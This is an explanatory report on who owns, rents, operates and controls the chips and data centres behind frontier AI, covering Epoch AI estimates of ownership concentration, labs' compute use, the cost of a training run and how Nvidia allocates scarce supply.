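# Who owns and controls the computing power behind frontier AI

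## What it means to own, rent and control AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It consists of a very large number of specialised chips and the buildings, electricity and cooling that keep them working. The heaviest users are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent companies, while others, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a larger company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest, mostly from cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from a few designers, mainly Nvidia.

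At a single site, one company can now own the chips, another can own the building, a third can operate the site, and a lab can pay to use it. Knowing who owns a chip is therefore not enough to tell who decides what happens on it.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in a modern AI model. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon makes Trainium chips. Because these chips differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The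 unit measures only rated speed, and how much of that speed a lab gets in practice depends on memory, networking and software.

Engineers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, after each batch. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, and one chip would also be too slow. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, which is in the range of recent frontier models. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so it would need about 1,600 years. A building with 59,000 H100e could finish in ten days at full speed, though real runs fall well short of that speed.

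To train a frontier model, engineers split the model and its data across thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results after every step, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle, so builders join them with fast dedicated networks. A group of chips linked this way is called a cluster. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, takes far fewer chips per copy and is easy to spread over many sites.

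The computing performance of the leading AI clusters rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled annually, according to Epoch AI's dataset of more than 500 clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, on current trends, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. That is more than any lab's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the fleet of OpenAI, probably the largest user at the time, at about 1.7 million H100e, roughly half of which OpenAI needed to serve its customers.

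A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses such machines. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, which may be different companies. People in the industry describe sites by their power draw. The largest known site by that measure is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment draws 1,037 megawatts.

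A cloud company, the host, rents out computing capacity to customers, its tenants. The biggest data-centre owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. All of them except Meta run large clouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The categories overlap. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, which it then rents to its own customers.

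### The hands a chip passes through

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, defines the parties by function, because one company often performs several functions. Google does, as shown by the path of one TPU v7 chip to Lake Mariner, a data-centre campus on the site of a former coal plant in Barker, New York.

Control over AI compute begins with the company that designs the chips. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, which co-designs proprietary chips with large data-centre operators, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). A designer that sells its chips decides what they can do, what they cost, who may buy them and who gets them first. A designer can also keep its chips for its own use.

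A foundry then manufactures the chip, most likely in Taiwan, where 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips are made, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. The foundry decides how much of its production capacity each designer receives, which limits how many chips each can get. Three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, can also limit supply, because an AI chip is useless without the fast memory that sits beside it. None of these manufacturers has any control over what the finished chip computes.

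The server builder then mounts the chips on boards and fits them into racks with power and network equipment. Its influence is over when the chips become usable. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server builder, and Epoch AI warns that weeks or months may still pass before the delivered hardware runs in a data centre. Sales figures therefore include chips that nobody can use yet.

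Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* identifies the rack's legal owner as AI XPV Platform, a vehicle that Broadcom announced in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as its first anchor investors, according to Apollo's press release (2026). The platform borrows money, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. An owner can ordinarily choose its tenant, set the rent, move the machines or sell them. AI XPV Platform has given up most of those choices by contract for the length of the lease, and it exists almost solely to hold the racks and the debt.

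Day-to-day control lies more with the operator, which at Lake Mariner is a company named Fluidstack. A data centre's operator controls the doors, electricity, cooling and network connection, and can measure how much power the racks draw. In an ordinary cloud service, the operator also issues the accounts, so it decides who can log in and can suspend a customer without disconnecting any hardware. If a tenant leases whole machines and manages its own logins, the operator loses that control over accounts but can still cut the electricity.

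The tenant decides what runs on the chip. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's share-sale filing that at most 27 percent of this went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to its model, Claude, while about two thirds or more went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how the pool is divided. Outsiders see the decision to begin a training run only in half-yearly totals, if at all.

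The person or business that uses the model is at the end of the chain. Users choose what to ask but have no say over the chip or the site. They may not deal with the lab either, since the hyperscalers' clouds also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Whichever company sells the access, lab or cloud provider, can close the user's account.

### Four roles, four companies

Owning the chips, owning the building and its power supply, operating the machines, and using them are four separate roles, and much confusion about who "has" compute comes from treating them as one. At Lake Mariner, a different party fills each role. AI XPV Platform owns the TPU racks. Project companies of TeraWulf, a developer with a background in cryptocurrency mining, own the buildings and provide the power. Fluidstack rents the buildings from them and operates the machines. Anthropic uses the machines, renting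 the racks from AI XPV Platform and paying Fluidstack for the space and services.

Epoch AI estimates that the first building became fully operational in May 2026, with 59,000 H100e and 42 megawatts. It projects 527,000 H100e and 378 megawatts once all three buildings are running in early 2027.

The leases differ in length, which affects who holds the stronger position later. Anthropic's rack lease lasts five years. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Fluidstack's building lease lasts ten years, with two options to extend by five more. When the first rack lease expires, Fluidstack will still hold a building with a working power connection that can house the next generation of chips, whoever owns them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run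 for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A site with a large grid connection and finished permits is hard to replace, so the party that controls it can outlast several owners of chips.

Some companies have no role today but would gain one if another company stopped paying. If Anthropic defaults on the lease of the racks, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale. If Fluidstack stops paying rent on the building, Google can cover the arrears and take over that lease. Google would then hold the lease on a building that Anthropic, a competitor of Google's own AI lab, depends on.

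Even specialists have trouble establishing who owns and uses AI compute. Epoch AI marks Anthropic as a "likely" user of the site. In July 2026 its entry for the campus, *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, listed Fluidstack as the owner and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, as a second user. By late August the entry had a new title, a smaller amount of compute and AI XPV Platform as the owner. The two versions do not seem to cover exactly the same machines, but the change is still a reason to treat any table of owners with caution. Epoch AI says that it attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria.

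Other sites divide the roles differently. At Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that they will amount to 1,019,000 H100 equivalents by November 2026. Oracle does not run the facility, which Crusoe builds. Lancium provides only the land and the power infrastructure, its chief executive told Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $15 billion for the buildings, according to TechSpot, while Oracle committed roughly $40 billion to Nvidia chips.

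A data centre under construction in Nueces County, also in Texas, has a more unusual arrangement. *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*, in Financial Express, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Hut 8 is building the data centre and will operate it, that Nvidia holds the lease, and that Lambda will fill it with Nvidia chips and sell the computing capacity to Anthropic. Nvidia is therefore both the chips' designer and the data centre's leaseholder, and it is also an investor in Lambda.

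In other cases, one company does nearly everything. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and deploys its own Trainium chips in its data centres, while Anthropic is only the user. SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis and trains its own models. SpaceX now also rents some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, so a frontier lab can end up renting compute from a rival.

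### What control means

Control over compute is the ability to grant, shape, observe or end another party's use of it. A host grants use when it signs a contract with a tenant. It shapes use through the contract's terms, the type of chip it offers, and where and when the chips are available. It observes use through accounts, network traffic and power draw, from which it can tell that a very large job is running but not what the model is learning. It ends use when it suspends an account, lets a lease lapse or switches off the power.

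Compute lends itself to being owned, rented and controlled because it is what economists call excludable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a supplier can restrict access to it. A rack of chips is in one place and stops running when its power is cut, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm from those who have copied it.

By this definition, ownership is a rough guide to control and sometimes a poor one. Epoch AI counts owners to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. This works well for Amazon or Google, which own the machines and run the service, but badly for a company like AI XPV Platform, which has legal title to machines that others control. The definition also separates control from use. Anthropic decides what its rented chips do,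 but it can cut off only its own customers.

Tenants do have some leverage, however. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and according to Global Data Center Hub, this promise to pay allows other companies to finance the sites. A host that evicted such a tenant would put its own loans at risk. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and UA.News, in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, reports the company's claim that this makes it less dependent on any one supplier. That is plausible up to a point, but a lab already short of compute has nowhere to move a large training run at short notice, and Anthropic reports in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

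Who owns, rents and controls compute affects who can train frontier models and through whom a government could detect or stop a dangerous training run. To train a frontier model, a lab needs money and, unless it owns the chips, someone to grant it enough linked chips in the right place at the right time. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies could serve as regulatory intermediaries, private firms through which a government applies a rule to their customers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the four capacities they identified: to secure the compute, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

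That proposal is easiest to apply when one company owns the chips, runs the building and issues the logins. At Lake Mariner, different companies hold different powers. Fluidstack can monitor the power meters, AI XPV Platform owns the chips but has no evident way to see the work run on them, and Broadcom can have the racks sold, but only after a default. A rule for "the cloud provider" would have to specify which of these companies it covers.

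A government could instead regulate companies further up the supply chain, where there are fewer of them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the three largest cloud companies account for 63 percent of cloud infrastructure, and one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. But a chip designer ordinarily learns little about how buyers use its chips, and a rule on training runs would depend on that information.

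## How concentrated ownership is, and who can train a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Data for early 2026 were not yet final. Epoch AI's newsletter reported the same finding as a rise from about 60 percent to about two-thirds, so the rise is better established than the exact level.

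Google owned the most, with the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, around three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, whereas the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Google's lead therefore depends largely on chips that Nvidia cannot withhold. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else, including neoclouds, SpaceX, universities and governments, owned a little under a quarter, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

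### How the estimate works

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from the designer's reported revenue and outside reports of average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells through server makers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch divides that half using financial analysts' estimates for each company.

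The researchers used Meta's capital spending to check its estimated share of Nvidia's sales. Analysts attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was building rapidly for AI. The researchers found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. Meta's plan to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024 allows a more direct check. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them that year, so Meta's share would have been about 12.5 percent, although Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

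Finally, the researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and report the median and a range that contains the middle 90 percent of results. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would move both estimates in the same direction.

The method leaves out chips smuggled to China, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates at a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025. Adding them to a world total of about 20 million H100e would lower the five hyperscalers' share by only about two percentage points. The method also assigns all TPUs to Google, which is likely to be a bigger problem. This made sense while Google kept them, but AI XPV Platform now buys TPU racks for Anthropic's use, and Epoch's researchers plan to revisit the rule.

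### What the H100-equivalent misses

The unit counts only peak calculation speed, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where that speed is usually the limit. For serving a finished model to customers, the size and speed of the chip's memory often matter more.

Nvidia's newer GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the older H200 as one. Epoch's Inference Performance Index instead estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent with a very long input. By that measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

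The choice of unit affects both the growth rate and the ranking of owners. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the capacity to run agents but only half of the 8-bit compute. Google's quarter of the world total, mostly TPUs, may therefore overstate its position in running agents. However, in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index of agent capacity predicted.

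### How much the labs use

OpenAI and Anthropic own little computing power themselves, so Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute five frontier developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
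| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at two data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence behind these figures varies a great deal in quality. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is weak evidence, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which is lower than the capacity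 figures suggest. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

The estimate for Google DeepMind starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owns. Almost a third of these were probably not yet running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. The researchers estimate that DeepMind uses 46 percent of the running chips and say this involves "significant guesswork". Meta's share is hard to estimate for the same reason. OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind could easily be an error, but its lead over Anthropic is much more certain.

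Which chips count as a lab's own is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers on machines that OpenAI probably cannot switch to research. Counting these machines could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent. Epoch AI leaves them out but includes the equivalent machines for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for those.

### Why most AI compute goes elsewhere

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of those chips were running yet. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running and the five labs used roughly 38 percent of them. If the delay is two quarters, 12 million were running and the share rises to about half, although the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most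 AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the labs' share at "probably" under half, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

A lot of AI work doesn't involve frontier models. Google and Meta use large models to choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that these recommender systems used about half of Meta's GPUs. The systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason not to give its frontier lab every chip. Cloud companies also rent capacity to smaller developers, to businesses that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to users of AI in fields such as video, biology and robotics. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how much computing power each use takes.

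A hyperscaler can therefore use its chips for its existing products, give them to its own lab or rent them to a competitor's lab, and each use leaves fewer chips for the others.

### Will the labs' share rise?

Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two labs started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five.

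Later estimates mostly support the argument. The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, so their combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, although the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are very rough. Growth in the world's supply has meanwhile slowed. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li reports only a 2.6-fold increase in the year to mid-2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a lab that quadruples its compute every year will double its share in about 19 months.

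It is less clear that the labs can keep quadrupling their compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the price of a GPU-hour rose by around 30 percent in early 2026, so some of the extra money bought no extra compute. OpenAI has forecast that its power capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

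Some of the growth also comes from taking over other labs' compute. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. The deal increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute but did not change the five labs' combined share.

Once the labs use most of the world's chips, they can add compute only as fast as the chip industry produces it. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings had already reached 2.5 percent of national output in the third quarter of 2026,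 about double its average between 2009 and 2024.

### What one training run would cost

Suppose a lab wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the lab gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 completes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the lab needs about 161,000 of them. Running each for 2,160 hours takes 347 million chip-hours, which cost about $870 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

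This run would have occupied more than three quarters of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2024, but only about 14 percent a year later. A lab with a lot of compute can train such a model while still serving customers and running experiments, but a lab with less has to stop most of its other work.

The cost also depends heavily on who is paying. An H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour on three-year contracts in August 2025, according to figures Epoch AI takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that price, the run costs about $450 million. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for GPUs that probably amount to 280,000 H100e. That works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, which would bring the cost of the run to nearly $1.6 billion. Google probably pays less than $1 per H100e-hour on its own TPUs, since it designs the chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin.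 The same run would then cost it less than $350 million, so owning chips is a large advantage even over a company that can rent all the capacity it wants.

Each of these sums covers at most one successful run. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including around $8 billion on compute. The $870 million run would account for only about a ninth of that compute bill. Much of the rest of such a bill pays for experiments, which used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than the final training runs did. Some large runs also produce nothing a company can sell. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, and never released the model. A lab must also pay its staff, buy data and serve the finished model.

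### Who is shut out

Universities cannot pay to train a frontier model on ordinary research budgets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private systems had outpaced those of governments and universities. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, according to findings quoted by Human Progress. Academic researchers can still study and adapt open-weight models, but they depend on companies to train and release them.

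A start-up can train a frontier model if investors give it billions of dollars. xAI, now SpaceXAI, was founded in 2023. It rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 and spent about $6 billion on Colossus in 2024. Few start-ups can raise that much, and training takes longer on a smaller budget. The start-up Reflection AI has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. If it pays the same price as Google, it gets about 46,000 H100e, and the example run would take it more than ten months. By then, competitors with larger fleets could have trained several newer models.

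Only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI development needs, and more than 150 have none, according to University of Oxford research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Many governments could afford $870 million for a training run, but they would find it much harder to obtain 161,000 linked chips, the electricity to run them and people who know how to use them. They could rent the chips abroad, but American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so a foreign company would control the government's access. Building an alternative would cost far more. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate that Europe would need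 close to $600 billion over ten years to become self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI.

### Developers that came close with less

Among the richest labs, more compute has not always produced better models. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for coding and agentic work. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding. Meta had about a million H100e available for its frontier lab but was still trying to catch up. Talent, data and research decisions also matter, at least among labs that already have several hundred thousand H100e.

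Chinese developers are a better test, because they have much less compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by only five points on Arena, a ranking in which people compare models' answers. By March 2026 the gap between the leading American and Chinese models was 39 points, or 2.7 percent. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But not all open-weight models come from developers with little compute.

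Heffernan also reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that tries to separate the effect of compute from other causes. It found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give American labs a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, compute mainly determines who reaches a given level first. Distillation makes it cheaper to follow, but only if someone else has already paid for the leading model and its outputs are accessible.

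These comparisons also require knowing how much compute the followers used. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in third countries. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists chips that Chinese companies use remotely and chips smuggled into China as its largest sources of uncertainty. A model that seems to have needed little compute may therefore have needed considerably more.

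## How chipmakers decide who gets chips

A company that can afford a large order of AI chips may still have to wait for them. In November 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that demand for its products still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia agrees on prices when customers order, rather than raising them until enough buyers drop out, so it has to decide whose chips to deliver first.

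### Why price does not settle the matter

Nvidia's prices generally do not move with short-term changes in its costs, according to its report for the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). When its components and manufacturing became more expensive in the autumn, the company honoured the prices in existing orders and expected its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products) to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. It plans to introduce new prices in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

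Nvidia could probably charge some customers much more. But its largest buyers come back every year and several design their own chips, so a steep price increase would give them more reason to move work off Nvidia's hardware. Auctioning chips would also send most of them to the few companies with the most cash, making Nvidia even more dependent on those companies. This explanation is an inference from Nvidia's commercial position, but it fits how the company has behaved.

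Because the price is fixed in advance, early delivery is worth a lot to a customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2026 that "compute is revenues" (Fortune, 2026). Suppose two labs pay the same price for the same number of chips, but one receives them six months earlier. That lab can complete two 90-day training runs and start selling the resulting models before the second lab has begun training.

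### Booking capacity years ahead

Nvidia has to order most of what goes into its chips long before delivering them. It needs production capacity at the foundry, fast memory, the substrates the chips sit on, and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and capacity rose from about $50 billion in the autumn of 2025 to $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Of the $390 billion, the company expects to spend $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later.

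These contracts seem to cover most of the supply Nvidia needs for 2027. Its revenue was about $294 billion in the first three quarters of the fiscal year that ends in January 2027, and it expected about $130 billion in the fourth, for a total of $424 billion. It forecasts 75 percent growth the next year, which would bring revenue to about $740 billion. At the gross margin it expects, 72 to 73 percent, those products would cost between $200 billion and $208 billion to make. Nvidia has already committed to buy $203 billion of supply and capacity in that year, although the match is not exact because some of those purchases will go into products it sells later. A customer who wants more than Nvidia planned for will depend on Nvidia finding extra capacity or another customer dropping out.

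These contracts also affect Nvidia's competitors, who need many of the same parts. Memory maker Micron had already contracted more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti. Kress indicated that Nvidia could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster, which a small chip designer can't easily match. JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest has said that AMD and Broadcom could benefit if Nvidia's ability to secure memory and wafers changed, NDTV Profit reports.

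Nvidia may have to pay for capacity its customers turn out not to want. Supply commitments are not customer orders and do not guarantee future revenue (Libnanews, 2026). Nvidia therefore depends on its customers' forecasts and has a reason to favour customers whose plans it trusts.

### From a forecast to a place in the queue

Customers tell Nvidia what they expect to need well before they can use it, and some of the largest sign agreements that cover several quarters. In November 2025, Kress said the company could already foresee half a trillion dollars in revenue from two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, for 2025 and 2026 combined (Nvidia, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

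These forecasts can be wrong even if every customer is honest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are planning production assuming that the same few labs will buy huge volumes from each of them. If three chipmakers each expect to supply the same one-gigawatt data centre, each will book memory and foundry capacity for it, and two of them will have booked too much. Meanwhile, the shortage looks worse than it is because all three are competing for the same components. Altman's warning is plausible, although he has an interest in making suppliers less confident of their position.

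Apart from export rules, Nvidia largely decides which customers to supply first. Its July report suggests that customers' ability to install the chips and pay for them matters. Nvidia warns that shortages of land, power and finished buildings can delay deployments, and a rack earns its owner nothing until it is installed. Some customers with investment-grade credit ratings get longer to pay for large orders, while Nvidia describes AI clouds and model makers as short of the financing they need to grow.

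A queue based only on readiness and credit would favour hyperscalers, which do well on both and already own the most compute. Nvidia partly offsets this by helping selected customers become ready, so it influences who can join the queue as well as who comes first. It guarantees leases on some sites and has promised to rent capacity from certain neoclouds if other tenants do not. But it expects its large cloud customers to secure their own land and power.

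Nvidia could use this discretion to punish customers who buy from its competitors, but its treatment of the largest labs suggests that it does not do so automatically. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, yet in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. Anthropic trains on Google's and Amazon's chips and still gets Nvidia's. But these labs are too important for Nvidia to lose, so their experience is weak evidence of how Nvidia would treat a small neocloud that has no comparable alternative and could go bankrupt if a delivery came six months late.

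Nvidia can also reward customers for their loyalty. With limited exceptions, the Ohio campus will house only Nvidia's computing hardware, under 20-year leases. OpenAI can still use AMD's chips elsewhere, but Nvidia's competitors have little chance of selling chips for that site.

Favouritism would be very hard to prove from outside, because Nvidia's accounts show revenue but not when each customer ordered. A competition authority would need each customer's order dates, promised and actual delivery dates, and purchases from other chipmakers. It would also have to rule out innocent explanations. For example, a customer that ordered AMD chips may have received its Nvidia chips late because its data centre was unfinished.

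### Who has been getting the chips

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 93 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue. It divides these sales into two groups, one for hyperscale customers and one for a broad mix of AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises. The second group includes the neoclouds.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($ billion) | AI clouds, industry and enterprises ($ billion) | All data-centre sales ($ billion) |
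|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 51.2 |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 89.0 |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 107.6 |

Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises almost tripled in a year, while its hyperscale sales rose 71 percent. This could be because Nvidia is deliberately spreading its chips among more buyers, or because hyperscalers are meeting more of their needs with their own chips. The sales figures fit both explanations. The trend is also not steady, since hyperscale sales grew faster than the others in the latest quarter.

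The boundary between the groups is also less clear than it looks in the table. Some hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, rent from AI clouds, and Nvidia attributes part of the growth outside its hyperscale group to these rentals. In the July quarter, Nvidia also moved one company from the broad group to the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed, and adjusted the earlier figures to match.

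### Why a direct customer may not be the user

Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, Libnanews reports from the company's accounts. Together they paid about $42 billion. They are not necessarily hyperscalers, because Nvidia also counts distributors, system integrators and server manufacturers as direct customers.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Nvidia's chips, builds them into racks and sells the racks to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI. The manufacturer is Nvidia's direct customer, and Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan. Microsoft is an indirect customer. OpenAI uses the chips but buys nothing from Nvidia or the manufacturer. If the same manufacturer also builds racks for Meta and Oracle, its share of Nvidia's revenue combines the purchases of all three companies.

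Direct customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue also change a lot from quarter to quarter. In the July quarter, Nvidia reported one direct customer at 16 percent of revenue. A year earlier it had reported two, at 23 and 16 percent. The shares can shift when a hyperscaler moves an order from one server builder to another, even though the same company uses the chips.

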